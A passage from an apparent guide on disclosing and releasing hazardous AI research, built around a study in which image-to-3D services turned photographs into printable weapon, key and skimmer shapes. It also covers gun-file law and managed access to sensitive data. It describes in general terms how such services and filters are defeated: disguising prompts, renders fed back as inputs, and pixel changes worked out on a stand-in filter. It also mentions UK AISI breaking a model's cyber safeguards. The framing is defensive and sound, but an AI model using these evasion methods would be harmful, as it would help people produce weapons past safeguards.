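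The objection is strongest for new work. A team that has finished its study already has the reproducible cases, the labels and perhaps a prototype filter, and can send them in a few hours. Withholding this material to make a point about labour would be hard to defend, because it mainly benefits the people the objects might injure. But adapting a filter to the company's system, maintaining it and retesting every new release could take months, so the company should pay for that work or do it itself. A finder who offers no help has still done their part by reporting the flaw, and the developer remains responsible for fixing it.

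Bug bounties mostly pay people to break guardrails, so someone who spends a month collecting hard negatives for repairs has nothing to submit. A consultancy contract through the researcher's university suits repair work better. The researcher should send the full report before discussing money, so that nobody can mistake the offer for a demand. The fee shouldn't depend on the result of the retest.

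Even a fair contract creates a conflict of interest. Someone who sells filters gains if the flaw looks serious, and whoever built the filter gains if the repair looks successful. Unpaid researchers can have a conflict too, since they may want further access or a job. A team can reduce the problem by finishing the text of its findings before it signs anything, refusing to give the company a veto over publication, and asking people who didn't build the filter to run the retest. The paper should state what the company paid for.

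The UK's AI Security Institute shows that a tester can help a developer and still criticise it. The institute says it both informs governments about AI's risks and helps leading developers strengthen their systems. OpenAI's system card includes the institute's finding that it broke GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round. But the institute is part of a government, and OpenAI would attract attention if it ended the arrangement. A small research group has much less protection if a company stops answering its emails after a critical paper.

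Close collaboration also makes the outsider responsible for its own security. On 28 July 2026, UK AISI noticed unusual data transfers during its tests of OpenAI models. According to OpenAI, UK AISI stopped the tests and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. A university group without that kind of monitoring should be wary of accepting a model that has no guardrails. It can usually be just as useful with labelled pictures and an ordinary account.

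Crediting researchers for their help costs the company almost nothing, and an academic may value it more than a fee. The two sides should agree on the wording, because "developed with researchers at" a university can sound like an endorsement of the whole product. It is safer to state what the researchers tested, on which version and when, and how often harmful requests still got through.

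## Choosing which files, images, code and data to release

Liu and colleagues finished their study with thousands of 3D shapes, a collection of photographs, the prompts and code for their experiments, and several trained filters. They withheld all printable files but released renders (flat pictures of the shapes), their evaluation code, and the scripts for generating and rendering shapes.

This division is sensible overall, but it sorts artefacts by format, which is a poor guide to how much harm an item can do. For example, a sharp photograph of someone's house key could help a burglar, so it may do more harm than a printable model of a toy gun.

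### Six questions for each item

A finder can list every artefact the study produced and ask the same questions about each:

1. Could someone cause harm with it as it stands?
2. Would it make a service that nobody has fixed easier to misuse?
3. Is an equivalent already available?
4. Who needs it to check the result?
5. Could the finder undo the release?
6. Is it lawful to share, everywhere that people could download it?

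An item that is dangerous as it stands, or unlawful to share, should stay out of the public release regardless of other considerations. For anything else, the finder has to weigh the risk of releasing it against its usefulness for checking claims. An equivalent elsewhere lowers the risk only if it is about as good and about as easy to find. If nobody would use the item to check a claim, there is little to justify even a small risk. When the balance is unclear, it is better to wait, because a team can still release the item later but can't recall it once strangers have copied it. In close cases, a useful rule from Transluce is to withhold content likely to "primarily benefit malicious actors rather than defenders".

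Splitting an item before testing it often helps, since many items have a harmless part that readers need and a risky part that they don't. The finder should also consider what the items do together. A script that generates shapes in bulk and a program that scores how dangerous they look are each fairly harmless on their own, but someone who has both can generate a hundred versions of an object and keep the ones that score as most dangerous.

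The table applies the test to the image-to-3D study on the assumption that VAST and Tencent have not yet fixed their services.

| Item | What Liu and colleagues did | What the test suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Total scores | Published them | Release |
| Text descriptions | Published them, with measurements of the printed objects | Release without exact measurements |
| Renders | Published examples | Release a few, hiding the details that matter on keys and skimmer parts |
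| Input images | Showed examples, announced no wider release | Release the harmless look-alikes |
| Prompts | Printed them in full | Release the scoring and viewpoint prompts, withhold the disguising ones |
| Evaluation code | Released it | Release |
| Generation scripts | Released them | Release for the open models, wait for the commercial services |
| Trained filters | Announced no release | Give to developers first |
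| STL files | Withheld them | Withhold |

### Scores and written descriptions

Readers need average scores to judge the study, and nobody can hurt anyone with them. An attacker could use the scores to pick the best service, but here the best open model was so close to VAST that the ranking is little help. A full spreadsheet would be riskier, because if it named the photograph that produced the most dangerous shape on each service, it would save an attacker a lot of trial and error. The paper reports scores by category of object, which is about the right level of detail.

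Descriptions are usually safe too, although text can contain a specification. A table in the paper compares the dimensions of the printed objects, including the firearm part, with those of real ones in millimetres. The real dimensions are probably easy to find, so the added risk is small. But readers only need the percentage error to judge how accurate the shapes were.

### Renders and input images

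If a shape is withheld but a render of it is published, readers can put the render into a service like the one that made it, because the services in this study turn pictures into shapes. Three in ten of the original test images were illustrations, a group that included computer renderings, and the models accepted them like any other picture. To retrain a generator to refuse, the researchers used 4,800 renders of harmful shapes as the inputs it had to learn to recognise.

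The risk of releasing a picture depends partly on its viewpoint. Across the models, pictures taken at an angle from above led to an average harmful-cue score of 3.65 out of 5, and pictures from underneath still led to 3.35. Only a side view, which shows little more than the object's thickness, clearly reduced both the danger and the resemblance. But a side view doesn't convince readers, and the picture that best shows them what the model produced is also the best one to feed to another model.

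Blurring the picture is an unreliable safeguard. Increasing blur, noise or blacked-out patches from mild to moderate did not measurably change the harmful-cue score for any of the six models, and even severe damage did not measurably lower it for VAST. Models fill in generic details, which are good enough for a knuckleduster.

Blurring or cropping images is a good precaution for keys, because a key with invented teeth won't open a particular lock, and for skimmer parts that must fit one machine. It is close to useless for hand-held weapons.

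The better argument for publishing renders of hand-held weapons and replicas is that they add nothing to what is already public. Anyone can find photographs of knuckledusters and pistols in seconds, and a shape rebuilt from a render would probably repeat the first model's mistakes. Publishing one render per object seems fine. A fix to the commercial services would lower the risk further but not remove it, because the same picture would still work on a downloaded model.

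Some images reveal much more about an object's shape than an ordinary render. The sheets given to the AI scorers include views from four sides, coloured to show which way each part of the surface faces. A few sample sheets are enough to explain the method, but the full set of thousands would substantially help anyone trying to rebuild the shapes. Interactive viewers on project websites can also give the shapes away. A viewer that lets visitors rotate an object usually sends the 3D file to their browser, where a moderately skilled person can save it, so embedding one usually releases the STL files a team meant to withhold.

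The input photographs mostly show things that anyone can look up, but a sorted collection is slightly more useful to an attacker than a web search, because whoever has it knows which pictures the models convert well. Releasing the photographs could also violate people's privacy, since some came from Reddit and may show a face, a home or the poster's keys. Transluce allows itself to redact sensitive personal information from what it publishes, and a team releasing photographs should do the same.

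Researchers should release all the images of harmless look-alikes, such as toy guns, if copyright permits. These images can't be used to cause harm, and developers and other researchers could use them immediately to train filters.

### The argument that the material is already public

Researchers who want to release a hazardous file can point out that similar files are already online. A search by Liu and colleagues is a good test of this argument. They looked for 83 of their objects on Cults3D, MakerWorld and Thingiverse, and found something of the same general kind for 85.54%, but the same object for only 42.17%.

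The general figure matters for knuckledusters, since any knuckleduster will do. For keys, only an exact match counts, because someone who needs the key to a particular door can't use a different design. The exact matches were mostly standard objects, such as common knuckledusters and famous pistols with a hobbyist following. Accessories for obscure guns were largely missing.

The search probably understates how many gun files are available, though a broader one might not find many more house keys. The three sites are mainstream and have rules to enforce. Cults3D blocks searches for several pistol brands, and the researchers found that sellers often put the better weapon parts behind a paywall or risked having them taken down. There are also specialist publishers such as Defense Distributed, a Texas company that distributes files for a working plastic pistol and for rifle parts from its own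 website.

Even so, the comparison is a weak reason to release the study's own STL files. The researchers could not find 48 of the 83 objects on any of the three sites, and a release would put those online. It would also collect the designs in one place with their scores, so users would not have to search for them or guess which were good. A file-sharing site can delete a listing after a complaint, but copies of a research dataset tend to spread to other archives and stay there.

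The argument is much stronger for renders and descriptions of common objects. It is also a fair argument against excessive secrecy, since withholding a picture of an ordinary knuckleduster protects nobody.

### Prompts, code and scripts

The paper's appendix prints three sets of prompts in full. The viewpoint prompts, used to make an image generator redraw an object from another angle, are so simple that publishing them reveals nothing useful to an attacker. The scoring prompts are the AI scorers' instructions for grading a shape. Publishing them was right, because without them nobody could interpret the scores or notice that the scorers were told to expect something harmful. An attacker could use them to pick out the most dangerous shapes, but could get much the same help by asking any capable model which shape looks most like a weapon.

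The disguising prompts are instructions for making an image generator draw a restricted object so that it looks harmless. Attackers hardly need them at present, because the services accept plain photographs. They would become useful as soon as VAST or Tencent installed a filter, since disguised replica guns were among the pictures that most often got past the researchers' own filter. The harm from publishing the prompts is probably modest, because the idea of a disguise is fairly obvious. But a general description and one or two examples would have let readers understand the experiment, and the researchers could have withheld the exact wording until the companies had a filter and had tested it against disguises.

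The evaluation code is the item that other researchers need most and attackers need least. It calculates scores and statistics from shapes that the user already has.

The decision is less clear for generation scripts. A customer can upload a photograph to VAST's website without a script, and the paper already lists the settings, many of them defaults. But a script is faster and can convert hundreds of pictures overnight. Releasing scripts for the four open models adds little, because their developers already publish code for running them. For the commercial services, the researchers could release the settings now and the script after a fix.

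The paper is also inconsistent about these scripts. In the ethics statement, the researchers say they will release only renders and evaluation code, but in the open-science statement they add the generation scripts. A developer or reviewer who read only the ethics statement would think the team had withheld the scripts. A single list of every artefact, with the release decision and a short reason for each, would avoid this kind of mistake and take an hour to write.

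Jailbreak prompts for a chatbot need more caution than the other materials, because the prompt may be the whole attack. The finder can usually separate the harmful question, the wording that gets it past the guardrails, and the answer. The topic of the question is generally safe to publish, but the answer generally isn't. Before a fix, the wording lets anyone misuse the model, and after a fix it may still work on a competitor's. Publishing the wording becomes reasonable once every affected developer has confirmed a fix and the finder has retested, but those conditions can never be met for a model that people have downloaded.

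### Trained filters

Releasing a trained filter can help attackers, even though the filter itself can't injure anyone. Someone with a copy can keep changing a picture until it passes, without any company seeing the failed attempts.

Liu and colleagues altered pixels to mislead a filter, but worked out the changes on a different filter, trained on a separate half of their labelled images. The altered pictures still made the target filter noticeably worse at catching keys, skimmer parts and firearm components. This suggests that an attacker doesn't need the company's own filter, only a similar one. Publishing the training images could have nearly the same effect as publishing the filter, because anyone could train a stand-in from them.

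The experiment may exaggerate the danger, because splitting the images at random probably put versions of the same photograph in both halves. That would make the two filters more alike than an outsider's filter and a company's would be.

Researchers do best to offer the filter to developers first and encourage them to retrain it on their own data, so that any public copy differs from the one in use. They can publish their training method and error rates straight away. If no company has adopted the filter after a year or so, publishing it carries little risk, because attackers can't use it to practise evading a filter in use, and a small site such as Lychee Generator might find it useful.

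Releasing the retrained version of Tencent's open model, which returns a cube when the input shows a restricted object, is easier to justify. It wouldn't help attackers, who can already download the original to make the dangerous shapes, and it would let websites that run the model try the safer version.

### The case for releasing more

When a study withholds its evidence, other researchers can't repeat the work, and readers have to take the results on trust. That is a real drawback here because the main scores come from AI models that agreed only moderately with human raters. Someone should rerun the scoring with different instructions to see whether the results hold.

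Other teams can repeat the experiments without the hazardous files. Four of the six models are open, so a team can take its own photographs, generate its own shapes and apply the published scoring code. It won't get identical numbers, but a similar result from new photographs is more convincing than a recalculation from the old data. Results from the commercial models are harder to repeat whatever the researchers release, because the companies can change their services at any time.

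A spreadsheet would resolve many of the remaining doubts about the study. It is unclear whether both companies received every image, and whether the filter's training and test sets contained versions of the same photograph. A list of code numbers, dates, responses and dataset assignments would settle both points without showing any weapons. A sceptic may need these records more than the impressive artefacts that researchers often associate with openness.

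The January notice went to two companies and some maintainers, but other firms make image-to-3D services too. Publishing the collection of labelled pictures would also improve defences, because any of these firms could use it to build a filter without asking permission. This is a strong argument for releasing the harmless half of the collection, but a weaker one for the harmful half, which most developers could assemble themselves in a few days.

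The hardest argument to answer for releasing a jailbreak prompt is that it puts pressure on the company. A company can more easily dismiss a jailbreak as theoretical when nobody else has seen it than after a reporter has pasted the prompt into the chatbot and printed the result. Schneier made the same point about software bugs, and experience with vendors largely supports it. But a credible demonstration can create that pressure without giving everyone the prompt. A finder can show the attack to a journalist or an independent expert who agrees not to pass it on. In the image-to-3D case, any reporter with a photograph can repeat the finding, so there is nothing to release.

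A team that publishes a test set should hold back part of it, including some of the harmless pictures, so that the finder still has unseen examples for retesting a fix.

These arguments justify releasing nearly all the code and records, and eventually most jailbreak prompts, but they give very little reason to release printable weapon files. Someone checking the scores can use renders or make new shapes. Only someone checking whether the objects print needs the original files, which is a reason to limit access to vetted researchers.

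### Printable files and the law

Defects in the files don't make them safe to release. Many of the shapes had defects, such as gaps in the surface, but ordinary printing software repaired all the ones the researchers checked. Sharing the files may also be a crime.

In the United States, federal export rules normally stop applying to technical information once it is freely available to the public. *§ 734.7 Published*, in the government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), makes an exception for gun files. A file posted online stays under export control if it is "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool and can produce a firearm or a firearm's frame or receiver. The person posting it may need a licence. The rule's two example file formats don't include STL, but one of them, AMF, is a close relative, so an STL file would probably count.

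The State Department controlled these files until 26 May 2021, when a court order took effect and the Commerce Department's rules replaced its own (Federal Register, 2021). The exception was still in force in August 2026. It doesn't cover knuckledusters, keys or skimmer housings, and a team with a file for some other gun part would need to ask a lawyer whether it applies.

State laws can be stricter. New Jersey makes it a crime to distribute digital models that may be used to print a firearm, magazine or firearm component to anyone in the state who isn't a registered or licensed manufacturer. This covers components that the federal rule leaves out, and design files that still need conversion before printing. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit explained that the law applies to such a file "irrespective of any other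 uses it may have", so a research purpose would not obviously help. The law probably doesn't cover a render, because a picture can't program a printer until it is turned into a model.

Several states went further in 2026. New Jersey now forbids unlicensed people to possess digital instructions for printing firearms, and a Washington law signed in March also targets the files, according to States Newsroom's *More states restrict 3D-printed firearms*. A researcher may break a possession law long before publication, just by saving a dangerous output to a laboratory computer. Distribution laws might also apply to a service that returns such a design to a customer in the state. Nobody seems to have tested that in court, but the possibility is worth mentioning in the report to the developer because its lawyers may be interested.

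New York's governor signed a budget bill with new 3D-printing offences on 27 May (LegiScan, *NY S09005 (2026)*). It is now a felony to sell or distribute code for printing firearms without both a gunsmith's licence and a federal firearms licence, according to Barros Farrar in *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*. She notes the concern that this could catch journalists and researchers who study home-made guns. The digital-rights group EFF had opposed the proposal, arguing that it would deter people doing lawful work while criminals would still get the files. EFF also pointed out that Colorado had dropped a similar measure over free-speech concerns.

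US courts have not settled whether the Constitution protects such files. In the New Jersey case, Defense Distributed argued that computer code is speech. The court held in February 2026 that code can be speech, but that the Constitution's protection of speech does not cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use. It did not decide that every gun file is code of this kind. The company lost because it said too little in its complaint about what its files expressed and did not identify which of the technical files were ready to print.

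The judges also discussed older cases in which professors wanted to publish encryption programs. One of those courts noted that researchers use source code to state ideas precisely and to help with peer review. On that reasoning, evaluation code that a team publishes for others to read has a good claim to protection. An STL file has a much weaker claim because it is a long list of triangles that hardly anybody reads.

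Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment automatically covers code that communicates something, or only covers it with further evidence of expression. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November (U.S. Supreme Court, *Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, 2026). By early December the court had not said whether it would hear the case.

Other countries have different rules. New South Wales, in Australia, makes it an offence to possess a digital blueprint for printing a firearm. Canada's Criminal Code also has an offence for printable gun data, but it requires a link to making or trafficking weapons, which should protect most researchers. China's Criminal Law punishes people who publish information online about making guns and other controlled items, if the circumstances are serious. This law may matter most to Liu and colleagues, who work at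 Chinese universities. The European, British and Chinese rules that their paper cites cover physical objects, so a team that checks only those rules still won't know whether it may share the files.

People in all these places can download files from a public archive. Defense Distributed itself screens visitors and withholds its files from unlicensed people in New Jersey and from anyone outside the United States. A university's data archive is not normally set up to do this.

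Sharing a gun file privately isn't automatically safer. The federal exemption for published information applies only to material open to everyone, so emailing an unpublished design abroad may count as an export, even if the recipient is a trusted researcher. A team that plans to show its withheld files to foreign reviewers should ask a lawyer before promising them access.

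## Letting others check results when material is withheld

A team that withholds its weapon files asks readers to accept a serious accusation against a company without seeing all the evidence. The team may have good reasons, but withholding the files would also protect a careless team whose shapes looked nothing like weapons. Liu and colleagues, for example, say in their main text that the printed firearm part matched the real one within a workable tolerance. Readers can tell that one dimension was well off only because the appendix gives the measurements.

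Most claims can be checked without releasing all the material to everyone. A team can usually work out who could check each claim and what that person would need.

### What conferences require

USENIX Security, one of the four leading academic conferences on computer security, has detailed rules on this. It required papers for its 2026 conference to include an appendix on ethics and another on open science. USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), which covers the 2027 conference, requires only the open science appendix.

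| | 2026 conference | 2027 conference |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics appendix | Required | Strongly encouraged |
| Open-science appendix | Required | Required |
| Examples of accepted reasons for withholding | Licences, attacks that would work before defences are in place, harm to people studied | Licences, "adversarial risk", harm to people studied |
| Material that will stay private | Share it with reviewers or explain why not | Share it with reviewers if at all possible, and explain any omission, such as one due to an NDA or the law |
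| Papers that repeat earlier work | Welcome | Not accepted |

A good reason for withholding one item doesn't justify withholding the rest. In its 2026 call for artefacts, USENIX accepts that authors may have to withhold interview transcripts or unpatched exploits, but expects them to publish everything else. It rejects papers, even conditionally accepted ones, if their authors withhold material without a satisfactory reason.

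Under the 2026 ethics guidelines, USENIX also expects researchers to report a vulnerability as soon as they discover it. It may reject a paper if they told nobody before submission and can't justify the delay. Authors must state whom they told and what happened as a result. They must also list everyone the work could affect, describe the harms that remain, and explain separately why they decided to do the research and why they decided to publish it. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) helps with listing those affected and includes worked examples from one laboratory's papers. USENIX still refers authors to the 2026 guidelines for 2027, and ACM CCS used them for its 2026 conference.

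Liu and colleagues' two statements meet some of these requirements, but in them the researchers don't explain why publication was worth the risk, or say whether reviewers could see the files or whether anyone else may ask for them.

Requiring a statement doesn't guarantee that anybody thinks hard about it. When USENIX made ethics sections mandatory, for 2025, it rejected over 20% of papers in the first round, mostly because the section was missing, according to Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*. Several of the 20 researchers they interviewed warned that too many rules encourage empty compliance, such as having a language model write the section. USENIX now expects most papers to need little ethical analysis and wants authors and reviewers to concentrate on those with new or substantial risks. A study that prints weapons is one of those, so it should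 include the appendix even though it is optional.

Machine-learning conferences have relied more on checklists. As of 2025, NeurIPS asked authors whether they had described safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, and let them withhold code if they gave a reason. ICML asked for a short statement about the work's effects on society. Authors can meet such requirements in a sentence or two, which rarely shows a reader what is missing from a study of dangerous outputs.

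### Showing the material to reviewers

The simplest substitute for publication is to let the conference's reviewers see the private material. USENIX restricts access to the committee members assigned to the paper, who may use the material only to evaluate it. Authors have three days after the artefact links become final to finish uploading, and can't change anything afterwards. This prevents them from quietly fixing problems in their evidence after a reviewer asks about them.

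Reviewers can open a file and see whether it looks like a knuckleduster, but they are volunteers with many other papers to review, so they are unlikely to print it and test its strength. Readers learn only that the paper was accepted, not which files the reviewers opened.

Authors also have to share the material through anonymous links, which are a poor way to send files for a printable weapon. A reviewer who lives where possessing gun files is illegal could commit an offence by downloading one. The team should ask the programme chairs before submitting, and could offer reviewers renders and percentage errors and explain that the law prevents it from sending the files.

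### Harmless stand-ins

Sometimes researchers can test a dangerous capability on something safe. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory study by Ikonomova and others, who wanted to know whether AI tools could redesign a toxin so that it still worked but no longer resembled the original. They used the tools to redesign benign proteins and tested those instead, so nobody had to make a toxin. The results suggested that the tools may not be good enough to preserve a protein's function while evading updated screening software.

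The same approach would work for the claim about keys. A team could buy twenty locks, photograph their keys, print what the service returns and publish every file, because the keys open only the team's own locks. That would be much better evidence than the single luggage key in the image-to-3D study. For the firearm part, a harmless bracket of similar size and complexity would show how far the service's copy of a typical shape departs from the original.

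Liu and colleagues already have some possible stand-ins, the shapes they deliberately spoiled to test their scorers. But they only filled the knuckledusters' finger holes and added a toy-like tip to the pistols, and someone with editing software could probably reverse both changes. The shortened keys are safer because part of the blade is gone. It is best to release only objects that were never dangerous.

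A harmless stand-in, such as a bracket in place of a pistol, can show what a model can make, but it can't show whether a guardrail works, since no filter should reject a bracket. The results may also be misleading if the model's training data contained many more pistols than brackets.

### Scoring rules, fingerprints and samples

Liu and colleagues have already published their scoring instructions and could safely release the individual human ratings too. A spreadsheet of the ratings, with code numbers in place of the pictures, would let readers recalculate how well the raters agreed with each other and with the AI scorers.

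A team can also publish a digital fingerprint of each withheld file, a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from the contents. Any change to the file produces a different fingerprint, and nobody can rebuild the file from the string. A trusted reader who sees the files two years later can recalculate the fingerprints to check whether these are the same files the team had at publication.

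That reader can pick 50 code numbers at random and ask to see those files and their scores, instead of inspecting thousands of shapes. If all 50 support the team's description, the share of misdescribed files in the whole collection could still be as high as about 7%, by the same exact method used earlier for the moderation rates. That is enough to rule out a collection that is mostly blobs. The reader has to choose the sample because the team would naturally send its best examples.

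### Replication by a trusted body

A fresh experiment avoids repeating any mistake in the original set-up. Other teams can easily rerun the basic image-to-3D experiment, but the printing tests involve weapon parts. A police forensic laboratory would be a good place for those tests, since it may already have authority to hold such parts. It could publish how many objects it tested and how many worked, and withhold everything else.

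The replication should happen soon after the original tests, with both sets of dates published. If the laboratory waits six months and the service then refuses the photographs, nobody can tell whether the researchers were wrong or the company has since added a filter. It may also be hard to find a willing replicator. Government institutes have their own priorities, and academics will have less reason to volunteer now that USENIX Security has stopped accepting replication papers.

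An expert can read the evidence in private, as Katie Moussouris did with the Fable 5 research. This takes less work than repeating the experiment, but the expert is judging only a report of it.

### Managed access in the toxin-screening study

Managed access means giving sensitive material only to vetted people under stated conditions. One of the most developed examples comes from biology, where companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer is asking for something dangerous, such as the gene for the poison ricin. Most of this software checks orders for similarity to known hazards. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, the company's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, began to worry in autumn 2023 that open-source AI tools could redesign a toxin so that the software would no longer detect it.

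Jacob Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies makes one of the screening programs, ran 10,000 AI-modified versions of a toxin through it, and it caught almost none of them, according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2025). The researchers worked entirely on computers, so they showed that the software could miss the designs, but not whether the designs would be toxic.

Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how the project grew out of a case study for a workshop. A small group there agreed that they were dealing with a "zero-day", the security term for a flaw that has no fix yet. The team then told DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers. Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* page lists contributors from makers of screening software (RTX BBN, Battelle and Aclid), DNA suppliers (Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies) and the nonprofit International Biosecurity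 and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS).

They worked confidentially for ten months, about five times Transluce's usual limit. An embargo that long is easier to defend when the people who can fix the flaw are working on it throughout.

Microsoft also calls the whole effort a "two-year confidential project", which is somewhat misleading. According to Microsoft Research, a preprint describing the process, results and recommendations dates from December 2024, ten months before the paper appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025. The general finding was therefore public after about a year, while the hazardous data and code stayed private.

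The partners developed patches for the screening software and distributed them before publication. Microsoft says the patches "have now been adopted globally", but doesn't give the share of DNA suppliers that installed them.

In July 2026 Wittmann and colleagues published a harder test of four patched tools, using shorter pieces of the redesigned sequences. Two tools performed well on pieces as short as 50 nucleotides (the letters of DNA), although US guidance at the time recommended screening only down to 200. One of the other two missed too many dangerous pieces and the other flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both did better.

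All four screening tools still depend on resemblance to known hazards. If AI tools learn to design working proteins that bear very little resemblance to those hazards, the current software will fail, and Wittmann and colleagues report that no replacement is ready for use. A patch also does nothing at a company that doesn't screen its orders. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, from the US think tank IFP, estimates that roughly 80% of commercial suppliers would have to screen to reduce the risk meaningfully. The US government has designed a screening system for federally funded science, but NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to extend the rules to everyone else.

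Before publishing, the team consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted full openness so that others could reproduce the work, while some wanted restraint. The compromise divides the data and code into several tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the software that someone could use to repeat the redesign.

Anyone who wants restricted material applies to IBBIS with their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms before receiving the material. The arrangement also has rules for releasing material once the danger has passed and for choosing a new custodian if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the arrangement permanently. *Science* accepted the arrangement, which Microsoft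 believes is a first for a leading journal.

The design is careful, but there is little public evidence of how well it works. Neither Microsoft's account nor the 2026 follow-up gives the number of people who have applied or the number IBBIS refused. The follow-up came largely from the original team, so it doesn't show that an outsider can get the data and publish a critical result. IBBIS again holds the supporting data, and the paper identifies the screening tools only by number, so a DNA supplier can learn from it that some tools are better than others, but not which one to buy.

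### What carries over to generative services

Nobody could recall the open-source design tools, so the toxin team and its partners improved the checks at DNA companies, which a would-be poisoner has to get past. Researchers who find a flaw in an open 3D model could similarly ask commercial printing services to screen the designs that customers send them. The effect would be smaller because anyone can buy a 3D printer and use it at home, whereas IFP describes complex gene synthesis as concentrated in a few suppliers and countries.

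Secrecy is also more useful in some cases than in others. Redesigning a protein toxin takes expertise, so withholding the software and designs denies an attacker something valuable. In the image-to-3D case, the method is just to supply a photograph, so managed access can only keep finished weapon files out of circulation. A universal jailbreak for a chatbot is much closer to the toxin case, because a few people need the exact wording and many others could misuse it.

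The biology project was also easier because the makers of the screening software cooperated, joining it as co-authors. VAST and Tencent, by contrast, are not known to have answered a letter.

Most university teams can't endow a custodian for each paper, so they would need a shared archive. One example is SOMAR, a social-media data archive at the University of Michigan. It offers some sensitive datasets as controlled downloads and others, such as those from a study of Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 US election, only inside a secure virtual environment. To use the secure environment, applicants supply a CV, ethics-review documents and a signed data-use agreement.

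Such an environment would suit the photographs and renders from the image-to-3D study. Printable gun files are harder to share this way, because showing them to someone abroad may raise the same export questions as sending them. The team would also have to find an archive willing to hold weapon shapes.

### A sample statement

This is how the image-to-3D team might have written its two appendices, with words in parentheses for it to fill in:

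> **Ethical considerations.** This study could help someone make a weapon, but it could also protect people from such weapons by showing developers what their filters miss. We ran the experiments because we found no earlier measurement of this risk. We are publishing because any customer with a photograph could discover the same flaw, and other developers need to know about it. We took legal advice before printing anything and destroyed the objects after testing. We notified VAST, Tencent and (open-source maintainers) on 21 January 2026 through (type of address), and sent reminders on (dates). By (date) we had received (replies). Some readers may try the method, and we cannot prevent that. **Open science.** We release our scoring instructions, evaluation code, average scores, individual human ratings, scripts for the open models, photographs of harmless look-alikes, and a list of every request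 with its date, the service's response and a fingerprint of the resulting file. We withhold the printable files because they could injure people and several countries restrict them. We withhold the scripts for the commercial services and the exact wording of our disguising prompts because neither company has confirmed a fix. We withhold most photographs of restricted objects, and our trained filters, because they could help someone evade a future filter, but we have offered both to the developers. Researchers with or without a university post, developers and public authorities may apply to (independent body) at (address), which will decide within 30 days and give reasons for any refusal. Where the law allows, approved applicants may inspect the printable files on a supervised computer but may not copy them. They may publish their conclusions without our consent. The body will review each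 restriction on (date one year after publication), and within 30 days of either company confirming a fix. We do not expect to release the printable files.

The version for anonymous review would leave out anything that identifies the team. The address should belong to an office, because a doctoral student's email account may stop working soon after graduation. The review date keeps a temporary restriction from becoming permanent just because everyone has moved on to other work.

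### Who should decide on access

The researchers know the material best, but they have a reason to refuse access to somebody who wants to prove them wrong. The company whose service failed has an even stronger reason to refuse. A conference committee is more neutral, but it disbands after the event, and requests for access may arrive for years.

An outside body is the best choice for handling access requests, if one is willing. For example, the immunology database ImmPort sends requests for its most sensitive studies to a separate repository at the US National Institutes of Health. The repository verifies each applicant's identity, reviews the intended use and requires the applicant to accept a data-use agreement.

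IBBIS is less separate from the research it controls access to. One of its staff co-wrote the *Science* paper and the follow-up, and Microsoft endowed the access programme. Nothing suggests that IBBIS has treated anyone unfairly, but a scientist who suspects that the study is wrong has to apply to a co-author's employer. Its review committee should therefore exclude the authors from decisions about their critics. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* calls independent replication part of "the lifeblood of science", and replication is only independent if the original authors can't choose who attempts it.

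A custodian can obstruct a critic without refusing access. It can leave an application unanswered until the critic's grant runs out, or approve it with a non-disclosure agreement so broad that the critic can't publish the errors they find. A seemingly neutral rule that applicants must belong to a recognised institution excludes independent researchers and most journalists. As a reason for refusal, "no legitimate need" can mean almost anything unless the custodian has defined it in advance.

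The custodian should therefore publish its criteria before the first request arrives. It seems enough to ask whether the applicant needs the material to check a specific claim and whether they can keep it safe. It shouldn't matter whether they expect to agree with the paper. A refused applicant should get written reasons and an appeal to somebody who had no part in the first decision. The custodian should also publish yearly totals of requests, approvals, refusals and waiting times, which would reveal any pattern of obstruction without naming anyone.

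Custodians will be right to refuse some applicants, because every copy they approve could leak, and punishing the person responsible under an agreement doesn't retrieve the file. A custodian that doesn't trust an applicant with the shapes can still run the applicant's analysis program on them and send back the totals. Before sending anything, it should check that the program's output doesn't contain the shapes themselves.

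A team that can't find an outside body to check the withheld material can still publish, but it should make weaker claims. It can state firmly that the services accepted the photographs, since any reader can test that. It should describe the printing results as its own unverified observations until someone else has seen the files or repeated the tests.
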